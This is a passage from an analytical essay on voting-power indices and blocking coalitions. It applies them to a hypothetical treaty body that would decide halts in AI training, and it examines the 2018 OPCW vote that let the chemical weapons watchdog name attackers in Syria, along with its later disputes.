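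The two sides also argued about blocs. An earlier study had found that the EU's four Mediterranean countries had a combined 32.2% share of power if they voted separately, but only 24.7% as a bloc. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why governments would form a bloc that made them weaker. Felsenthal and Machover answered that these were shares on the normalised index. On the absolute measure, the bloc would have 35.5%, compared with a total of 32.5% for the four countries separately. That total means little, because two countries can both be decisive in the same vote.

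On procedure, Felsenthal and Machover replied that an analyst can combine several voting bodies into one larger game. Suppose a halt in the twelve-member example needed a majority of a five-member scientific panel and then eight votes from the governments. If everyone votes by coin toss, each scientist's vote decides the result 7.3% of the time and each government's 8.1%, so they have almost equal power. This only partly answers the objection, because the calculation includes the panel's power to block a halt but not its power to word a finding that governments can amend only unanimously.

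### How equal probabilities depend on the list

Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, raised a harder problem for defenders of the indices. Someone who knows nothing about the future may treat every possibility as equally likely, but the result then depends on how they list the possibilities.

When a member is assumed to be equally likely to favor each option, the results depend on how the options are listed. If the options in a trigger body are "halt" and "no halt", each member has a 50% chance of voting yes, and a body with the eight-vote rule makes a finding 19.4% of the time. If they are "no halt", "three-month halt" and "six-month halt", and members who want either kind of halt vote yes, each member's chance of voting yes rises to two-thirds and the body makes a finding 63.2% of the time, even though nobody has learned anything new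 about the members.

This is another reason not to use a body's power to act as a forecast. Comparisons between members with the same rights are less affected. Each of the twelve members has one-twelfth of the power on either list, although its chance of deciding the result rises from 16.1% on one to 23.8% on the other.

The exchange became sharper in 2001. *Even More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (Garrett and Tsebelis, 2001) called for a moratorium on new index-based studies and dismissed the constitutional argument as a "mantra". Holler (2001), in a reply also called *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, defended the random orderings behind the Shapley–Shubik index as a way to represent preferences that nobody knows yet.

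### Building preferences into an index

Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt tried to satisfy both sides in 1999 with a strategic power index. They place each member's ideal policy and the status quo on a scale, work out what the members would decide, and measure how far the decision is from each member's ideal. They repeat this for many possible sets of positions and take the average. A member's power is

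Ψ = (Δ of a dummy − Δ of the member) / Δ of a dummy

where Δ (delta) is the average distance from the decision, and the dummy is an imaginary member with no vote. A member that does no better than the dummy has a power of zero.

Felsenthal and Machover proved that this index is a constant multiple of the absolute Banzhaf measure if all positions are independent and equally likely and the set of possible policies is perfectly symmetrical. With only two possible policies, the two measures are identical. Under the eight-vote rule, a member gets the result it voted for 58.1% of the time, so its average distance is 0.419. A dummy's average distance is 0.5. The member's distance is 16.1% smaller than the dummy's, and 16.1% is also the absolute Banzhaf measure for that rule.

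In *Strategic Power Revisited*, Napel and Widgrén (2002) objected that the strategic index confuses power with success. In their example, three voters choose between −1, 0 and 1, and the status quo is 0. Voter 1 always wants 0, while each of the other two is equally likely to want any of the three. The decision is on average 2/9 from what voter 1 wants and 4/9 from what each of the others wants, so voter 1 appears most powerful. But the decision would be just as close, on average, to the wishes of someone with no vote who always wanted 0.

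The same mistake would be easy to make in a trigger body. If twelve members vote by coin toss, a halt needs eight votes, and training continues by default, a non-member government that opposed every halt would get the outcome it wanted 80.6% of the time.

Napel and Widgrén proposed measuring a member's marginal impact instead, meaning how much the outcome would change if that member acted differently. An analyst who knows everyone's position can calculate this for a single decision. Otherwise, the analyst can average it over many possible positions, and the traditional indices are special cases of that average.

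The twelve standards of evidence from the veto-player analysis illustrate this. Under the two-veto rule, a halt starts when the evidence reaches 8, the American standard. If the United States raised its standard to 9, the evidence needed would also rise to 9, but a one-point change in any other member's standard would make no difference, so the United States has all the marginal impact. If nobody knows the standards and every ranking of the twelve members is equally likely, the American standard has a 34.1% chance of determining the evidence needed, which equals the United States' Shapley–Shubik index. China's chance is the same. The two methods give different results for this body only because one includes the governments' positions and the other treats them as unknown.

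### Does a measure with preferences in it measure power?

Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, rejected the idea of basing a power index on players' preferences. They define power as a generic ability to affect outcomes. This ability comes from the game form, which is the set of moves open to each player and the outcomes they lead to, and not from what the players want. They compared "powerful" to words such as "soluble", since salt is soluble even while it sits dry in a jar.

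In *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Napel and Widgrén (2005) argued that power comes in degrees, just as some salts are more soluble than others, and that measuring it means finding out how much someone has. They pointed out that the Banzhaf measure has the same formula as one engineers use to measure how important a component is to a machine's reliability. But governments, unlike components, anticipate one another's moves. For example, what Libya's ruler Muammar Gaddafi could achieve depended on how the American government reacted to what it believed he wanted. Preferences therefore help determine which outcomes a player can achieve.

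Napel and Widgrén also doubted that anyone could draw a firm line between what a player can't do and what it won't do. Braham and Holler would let an analyst remove the lift from the options of someone with a phobia of lifts, but not from those of someone who always takes the stairs for exercise. Napel and Widgrén replied that a strong dislike shades into a phobia.

Each side is right about a different kind of member. A government with a veto can block a finding whatever the other eleven want, so its power to block is an ability in Braham and Holler's sense. Under the eight-vote rule, a government needs four partners to block a finding, and whether it can find them depends on what the others want, as Napel and Widgrén say. Getting a finding passed also depends on what the others want, even for a government with a veto.

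### Tests against elections and budgets

In 2003 the economist Max Albert argued more broadly that voting-power analysis was measurement without theory, because its numbers rested on no tested account of how people vote. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested one such account, the assumption that everyone votes by coin toss, in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*.

If voters tossed coins, individual differences would cancel out more in larger electorates, and the typical percentage margin would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, an exponent of −0.5. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, so its margin would typically have been about a sixth as wide. Gelman and colleagues fitted a curve to every state's presidential results from 1960 to 2000, and the best-fitting exponent was −0.16. The exponents for elections to American legislatures and for European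 national elections were also much closer to zero than to −0.5.

The reason is that voters move together in response to a recession or a scandal. To check this, Gelman and colleagues removed the national swings from the presidential data and broke up the regional swings by shuffling congressional districts at random between states. The exponent in the shuffled data was −0.494, almost exactly what coin tosses would produce.

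The finding matters for designers who want every citizen to have equal influence. Under the coin-toss model, a country's votes should be proportional to the square root of its population, so a country with 100 times as many people as another would get ten times as many votes. Gelman and colleagues concluded that votes roughly proportional to population are fairer. With an exponent of −0.1, which roughly fits their data, the larger country would get about 63 times as many votes.

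Their data come from elections with many thousands of voters, so they are weaker evidence about a committee of twelve governments. But the votes of governments reading the same test results would probably also be correlated. Felsenthal and Machover treat a priori power as a benchmark, to which an analyst can add what is known about preferences, and never offered it as a forecast.

The best-known evidence for the indices comes from the EU budget. In 2004, Heikki Kauppi and Mika Widgrén compared EU countries' voting power with their budget shares. According to Petróczy and Csató, Kauppi and Widgrén found that power politics could explain as much as 90% of those shares. Vera Zaporozhets and others later suggested that power may play a smaller, though still significant, role.

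Even the higher figure would not show that an index can predict who blocks a finding, because a finding, unlike a budget, is not a prize to divide. Some countries may also have used the same bargaining strength to win both extra votes and extra money when they negotiated the treaties. According to Kovács and colleagues, Michel Le Breton and others argued in 2012 that the standard indices, Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik, are inadequate even for dividing money, and proposed another measure from game theory, the nucleolus. The budget evidence would be most relevant to a trigger body whose members traded votes for chips or exemptions.

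### Work since the exchange

Later research has narrowed the dispute over the Commission's role. Kovács and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Napel and Widgrén, which found that standard indices come quite close to a strategic measure if the Commission's preferences are drawn at random from the same range as the governments'. Garrett and Tsebelis had assumed that the Commission wanted more integration than any government did. The accuracy of the indices therefore depends on how closely the proposer's preferences resemble the governments'. The standard indices would be a poor guide for a trigger body if its secretariat, hired to watch for danger, wanted halts more often than any member government, as it might well do.

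A 2018 study by Sascha Kurz and others gave the Shapley–Shubik index some support. The study's model places voters on a scale, gives each country's delegate the position of that country's middle voter, and treats opinions in different countries as independent. Petróczy and Csató report that, in a large assembly, a delegate's chance of casting the decisive vote approaches the delegate's Shapley–Shubik index, not the Banzhaf measure.

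Marcin Kleinowski's 2024 model of the EU Council is closer to what Garrett and Tsebelis wanted. According to Petróczy and Csató, it drops the assumption that all coalitions are equally likely and excludes some because the Commission sets the agenda. A 2025 study using the same model found that after the United Kingdom left the EU, the seven most populous countries became substantially better able to build a blocking coalition. Other researchers, including Kovács and colleagues, still use the ordinary indices.

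### Fair rules, likely outcomes and the life of a treaty

Much of the disagreement over power indices disappears once it is clear which question is being asked. Napel and Widgrén contrast the question of which voting weights would be fair with the task of advising Margaret Thatcher during the negotiations on the Single European Act, where the adviser should obviously consider what other governments want. Koenig and Braeuninger (2000) similarly distinguish choosing a voting rule from making choices under it, since governments choose rules without knowing what they and others will want from future proposals.

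Power indices can help to answer whether the United States and China should have equal rights in a trigger body, because that is a question about fair rules, but they are almost worthless for forecasting whether the United States would block a finding next spring.

The veil of ignorance fits a trigger treaty less well than it fits the EU. A treaty that gives vetoes to two named countries does so because they have most of the chips, so its designers cannot set aside who those countries are, though they can still set aside what the two governments want today.

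How long the rules will last also matters. Suppose the American standard is 8 and China's is 6 when the treaty begins, and the other ten states' standards are as before. Suppose also that every four years there is a one-in-three chance that events completely reshuffle all twelve standards. The table shows how likely each member's standard is to be the one the evidence has to reach under the two-veto rule. The one-in-three figure is invented, so only the direction of the change matters.

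| Time since the treaty began | United States | China | Ten other states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 years | 78.0% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| 12 years | 53.6% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| 20 years | 42.8% | 29.6% | 27.6% |
| Standards completely unknown | 34.1% | 34.1% | 31.8% |

A designer who expects a vote within a year or two should rely mainly on today's positions. Over twenty years, China's veto matters more than two-thirds as much as the American one, although it has no effect when the treaty begins. An American negotiator who granted China that veto as a harmless concession would be making a mistake that consulting the index could have prevented.

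The hardest thing to judge is how stable the preferences are. Garrett and Tsebelis could point to divisions in Europe that had lasted for years, such as that between the richer north and the poorer south. The positions of the United States and China on AI are much newer. In November 2026 Trump opposed global regulation while Xi called for coordination, but the American position could change after the 2028 presidential election, and a serious accident could change either government's position sooner. Napel and Widgrén give the example of mad cow disease, where news of a first case could quickly change a government's views on farming and trade.

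Some interests are likely to outlast a government's current policy. The United States and China both have large AI industries, and whichever is ahead will usually lose more from a halt. If China took the lead, the two governments might swap positions while their underlying reasons stayed the same. It would therefore make sense to test a draft treaty with the positions reversed before relying on an average over every possible set of positions.

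### The list of blocking coalitions

None of these objections affects the list of who can block. Under the eight-vote rule, any five of the twelve members can stop a finding, so there are 792 minimal blocking coalitions. Under the two-veto rule there are 254: the United States alone, China alone, and 252 groups of five drawn from the other ten states. These numbers follow from the treaty and don't depend on members' preferences. An analyst needs the disputed assumptions only to turn the list into an index, which requires deciding how likely each combination of votes is.

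Procedure still matters for a complete list of who could block a halt, because a secretariat belongs on that list if only it can bring a case. In the EU, the Council could require the Commission to make a proposal, so the Commission could not keep an issue off the agenda by doing nothing.

Removing coalitions from the list because their members seem unlikely to agree would be a mistake. Suppose a proposed finding would start a three-month halt. Three governments oppose any halt, and two others want twelve months and vote no in the hope of a stronger proposal. Together they have the five votes needed to block. Garrett and Tsebelis excluded this kind of holding out from their model because they assumed that a failed proposal would not soon return. That was reasonable for EU laws, but a trigger body could vote again a month later, after new tests.

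## The 2018 vote that let the chemical weapons watchdog name attackers

A list of blocking coalitions covers only one body, but governments blocked by a veto there can sometimes take the same question to another. They did this in June 2018 at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, after Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to end an inquiry into gas attacks in Syria. The OPCW's members, none of which has a veto, gave its staff the power to name the attackers. The rules and most of the votes are public, and readers can judge from the eight years of events since then how much the losing side could still obstruct.

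### How Russia ended the joint inquiry

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The mechanism blamed some attacks on the Syrian government, an ally of Russia, and others on Islamic State.

The inquiry's mandate was due to expire on 17 November 2017. On 24 October, 11 of the Council's 15 members voted to extend it for a year, but Russia vetoed the extension, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Russia wanted to wait for the inquiry's report on a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, due two days later. The inquiry blamed Syria in that report. Sanders-Zakre's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* recounts that Russia rejected the findings and vetoed another extension on 16 November. The next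 day Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension, according to UN News' *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel* (2017), and the mandate expired.

A rival draft that Russia supported won only four of the nine votes it needed. Russia did not need to win, because the inquiry would end by default. If the mandate had been open-ended, Russia would have needed nine votes to close the inquiry, and the United States, the United Kingdom or France could have vetoed the closure.

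### Finding a body without vetoes

The United Kingdom, the United States and nine other countries requested a special session of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where every member has one vote. Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a session, and it goes ahead if a third of the members support it. There were 192 members at the time, so the request needed 64 supporters, and opponents could have blocked it only if 129 members had withheld support. More than 64 members supported it, according to the OPCW (2018). The British government told Parliament that no member had obtained a session this way since 2002 (Parallel Parliament, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2018).

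The OPCW's Conference of the States Parties first seeks consensus. If it finds none, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours and keeps trying. After that, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and the *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013) count members who abstain as not voting. An opponent could therefore delay a decision by a day, but would need more than a third of the votes cast to defeat it. The 2018 vote would have been harder to win in the 41-member Executive Council, where a matter of substance needs 28 votes, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no.

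### Eighty-two votes to twenty-four

The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists 152 countries as attending and names those that voted for and against the British draft. Eighty-two countries voted for it, and 24 voted against, including Russia, China, India, Iran and Syria. The draft needed two-thirds of the 106 votes cast, or 71, so 36 no votes out of 106 would have blocked it.

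The official report does not record abstentions. McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a review of 2018 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives 26, while The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria*, a blog analysis of OPCW votes, gives 27. The difference does not affect the result. If McLeish's figure is right, another 20 countries attended the session but did not take part in this vote.

The opponents were 12 votes short, but what they would have had to do depends on where the votes came from:

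- If they had converted supporters into opponents, 12 would have been enough.
- If every supporter had held firm, they would have needed 18 of the abstainers to vote no.
- If they could only persuade supporters to abstain, they would have needed 35.

They could not have stopped the vote by walking out either. A quorum was a majority of the 193 members (including Palestine, which had just joined), or 97. If all 24 opponents and all 26 abstainers had left, 102 countries would have remained.

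Only 42% of the OPCW's members voted for the decision. Under the Executive Council's rule, which counts all members, it would have needed 129 votes and fallen far short. Choosing the Conference therefore helped because no country had a veto there and governments that wanted to stay out of the dispute did not count against the proposal.

Both power indices give Russia exactly as much power in this vote as Vanuatu, which voted yes. This correctly describes the voting rule and explains why Russia preferred the Security Council. But the standard assumption that each state votes by an independent coin toss would have been useless for forecasting the result, since 106 such voters would produce at least 71 yes votes only about 0.03% of the time.

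Earlier votes were a much better guide to the vote on the British draft. Russia's allies proposed five amendments, and each won between 19 and 23 votes. The last one lost by 78 to 23, with 77% of those voting against it, and the same share then supported the British draft. Penrose's test for blocs averages 1 when members vote independently, but it averages about 32 over the five amendments and the draft. Shared opinions about Syria could produce a figure like that as easily as loyalty to a bloc could.

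### One vote in place of many

The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, required its Technical Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. This applied to cases in which an existing OPCW mission had found that an attack had taken place, or probably had, and on which the joint inquiry had not reported. The decision also let the Director-General help any member that asked to identify the perpetrators of a chemical attack on its own territory.

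The Secretariat's staff would report their conclusions to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General without asking governments to approve them. The decision also set no expiry date, so supporters would not have to win renewal votes as they had in the Security Council each time the inquiry's mandate ran out. Russia would need a two-thirds vote at the OPCW to take the new power away. In November 2018, Russia and China made a milder proposal, for a working group to review how the OPCW would carry out the decision. According to McLeish, they lost by 82 votes to 30, with 31 abstentions.

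### Russia's legal objection

Russia rejected the decision as illegitimate. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) argued that the Convention gives no part of the OPCW a mandate to assign blame, and that members would have to amend it under Article XV to add one. Russia also argued that only the Security Council can take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is a major part of that power.

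A single no vote defeats an amendment under Article XV. If the other members had accepted Russia's reading, Russia would have regained the veto it lacked under the Conference's ordinary rule.

Supporters based their reply on Article VIII, which the decision cites. The article lets the Conference decide any matter within the Convention's scope, including questions about the Secretariat's powers, and makes the Conference responsible for reviewing compliance. It also has the Secretariat carry out functions that the Conference delegates to it.

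The Convention's text seems to favor the supporters, since a report that names an air force compels nobody to do anything and so hardly seems a coercive measure. Still, the Convention does not mention attribution, and others shared Russia's unease. Malaysia, which did not vote against the decision, later called it a "rushed job". The members were also judging the extent of their own powers. The rules allow a separate vote on whether the Conference is competent to adopt a proposal, but the same governments would have voted on that too, and the session report does not list such a vote.

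### Attacking the budget

The new team needed money from the OPCW's budget, which needs fresh approval. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted on the 2019 budget, which included funds to carry out the June decision. McLeish gives the result as 27 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. The budget failed by one vote because the five opponents, the eight abstainers and one member that did not vote made up exactly the 14 needed to block it.

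At a later meeting, the Council voted by 29 to 3, with 7 abstentions, to send the draft budget to the Conference, according to CBW Events. The budget had usually passed by consensus, and Reuters (2018) reported that the Conference was about to vote on a budget for the first time. Iran and Russia proposed three amendments, all of which failed. The budget then passed by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. It needed 84 of the 126 votes cast, so 43 votes against would have blocked it.

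Some governments that disliked the new power were unwilling to block the OPCW's whole budget to stop it. India had voted against the June decision and backed Iran's proposed changes to the budget, but it abstained on the budget itself because it supported the OPCW's work, according to the Embassy of India in the Netherlands. If the supporters had paid for the team through a separate fund, those governments could have opposed that fund without threatening inspections they valued. The supporters did need a separate fund for computer systems, which passed by 94 votes to 26, with 23 abstentions, a slightly smaller majority than the main budget had won.

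Opponents had more success where the OPCW still worked by consensus. Its review conference, held roughly every five years, met later that November and ended without a consensus report because members could not agree on attribution.

### Refusing to recognise or help the team

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019, a year after the vote (OPCW, 2026). Syria's government would not cooperate with it. When the team blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack on Saraqib, Syria's foreign ministry rejected the "so-called" team's report (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*).

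Despite the refusal, the team had attributed six attacks to the Assad government's forces in five reports by January 2026, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. Three were on Latamneh in 2017, and one each on Saraqib, Douma and Kafr Zeita. But the work was slow. The first report came out in April 2020, three years after the attacks on Latamneh, and the fifth came out more than nine years after the October 2016 attack it covered. By then Bashar al-Assad had fallen, and Syria was cooperating with the team for the first time, according to Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026).

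After the findings, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days in July 2020 to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities it had used in the Latamneh attacks, and to correct its earlier declarations. Assad's government did none of this, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. In response, the Conference voted in April 2021 to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. The OPCW had never before imposed such a penalty, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

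Opposition had weakened by 2021. The Trench found that of the 24 countries that voted no in 2018, two voted yes in 2021 and eight abstained, while no country moved from yes to no. The suspension needed 68 of the 102 votes cast. If every supporter had still voted yes, opponents would have needed 29 of the 34 abstainers to vote no to defeat it.

Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) called the penalty "largely symbolic". Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it lost only one vote among 193. A harsher penalty would probably have had to come from the Security Council, where Russia still had its veto. Moving to the OPCW had kept Russia from vetoing a finding of blame, but Russia could still veto punishment by the Council.

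### Getting the rights back

Inspectors made rapid progress only after Assad fell in December 2024. The new authorities recognised the team's mandate, opened sites that Assad's government had never declared, and handed over documents. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Assad's government had kept them hidden despite four reports by the team, an ultimatum and the loss of its vote.

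Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only after the Director-General reported that it had completed every step the Council had demanded. That condition proved too strict for a government that was cooperating but had inherited an incomplete record. In November 2025 the Conference let the Executive Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", in the words of the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026. Ten days earlier, according to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised were still unresolved.

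The members thus replaced a technical test for lifting the penalty with a political one. They had good reason to, and they declared that the decision set no precedent. A body ruling on AI capability triggers could face the same pressure to lift a halt if a developer had fixed the main danger but could not yet meet every condition.

The table follows the dispute from one decision to the next.

| Decision | Votes needed | Enough to block | Result |
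|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the joint inquiry (Security Council, October 2017) | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | Russia alone | Vetoed, 11–2 |
| Hold a special session (OPCW members, June 2018) | Support from 64 of 192 | 129 | Held |
| Let staff name attackers (Conference, June 2018) | 71 of 106 cast | 36 | Passed, 82–24 |
| Approve the 2019 budget (Council, October 2018) | 28 of 41 members | 14 | Failed, 27–5 |
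| Approve the 2019 budget (Conference, November 2018) | 84 of 126 cast | 43 | Passed, 99–27 |
| Cooperate with the team (Syria) | No vote | Syria alone | Refused until Assad fell |
| Suspend Syria's rights (Conference, April 2021) | 68 of 102 cast | 35 | Passed, 87–15 |
| Restore Syria's rights (Council, July 2026) | 28 of 41 members | 14 | Passed by consensus |

Russia could block the inquiry by itself in 2017, but it needed 35 other states to vote with it to block the replacement in 2018. Syria could not stop the decision with its one vote, but it could still refuse to cooperate, and no majority could take that power away. An analyst who looked only at the voting rule would have seen that Russia's position was weak but missed Syria's power to refuse.

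### What carries over to an AI finding

A government that relies on a veto in one part of a treaty body has to check what the other parts can do. In the twelve-member example, suppose a council makes findings under the two-veto rule, but an assembly of the same twelve states can decide any matter within the treaty by two-thirds of votes cast. If the United States and China voted no in the assembly and six states abstained, the remaining four could pass a finding, so the two council vetoes would give them little protection. Either government would probably insist that only the council could make findings, or refuse to sign.

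An AI testing team would also benefit from having a standing power. If governments had to renew its mandate every year, opponents would get a new chance each time to end it. Supporters of a permanent team with the power to publish its own conclusions would have to win the vote on its mandate only once, although they would still have to defend its budget.

Funding could be a bigger weakness for a trigger body than it was for the OPCW. OPCW members pay according to the UN's scale of contributions, and a member loses its vote once it owes two full years' payments. If a trigger body copied these rules, the United States and China would probably pay a large part of its costs. Either could stop paying and keep its vote for nearly two years, which might be long enough to cripple the testing of new models.

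Access would be harder too. The team could reach conclusions without Syria's help because a gas attack leaves victims, witnesses and contaminated ground, whereas an unreleased AI model may leave no evidence outside its developer's computers. A government that kept testers out could then block the finding itself, as well as any action based on it. A finding that took three years would also be of little use, because the developer might replace the model within months.

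The case is least useful for predicting how a state would respond to a halt, because the decision didn't require Russia to stop an industry of its own. Russia was protecting an ally, and losing the vote did it little harm beyond embarrassment, so it could denounce the decision and stay in the OPCW. The United States or China, facing a halt to its own companies' most valuable work, would have much stronger reasons to defy the vote or leave the treaty.

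Attribution also imposed nothing by itself. The OPCW could finish its job by publishing a report, whether or not Syria accepted it. A finding that triggers a halt, however, achieves its purpose only if the chips stop running, and the government that lost the vote may be the only one able to enforce that. That government could also borrow Russia's legal argument and claim that it had no duty to obey because the body had exceeded its powers. This claim would be weaker if the treaty expressly let the body order a halt, but the government might still not comply, just as Syria hid its weapons despite its undisputed duties under the Convention.
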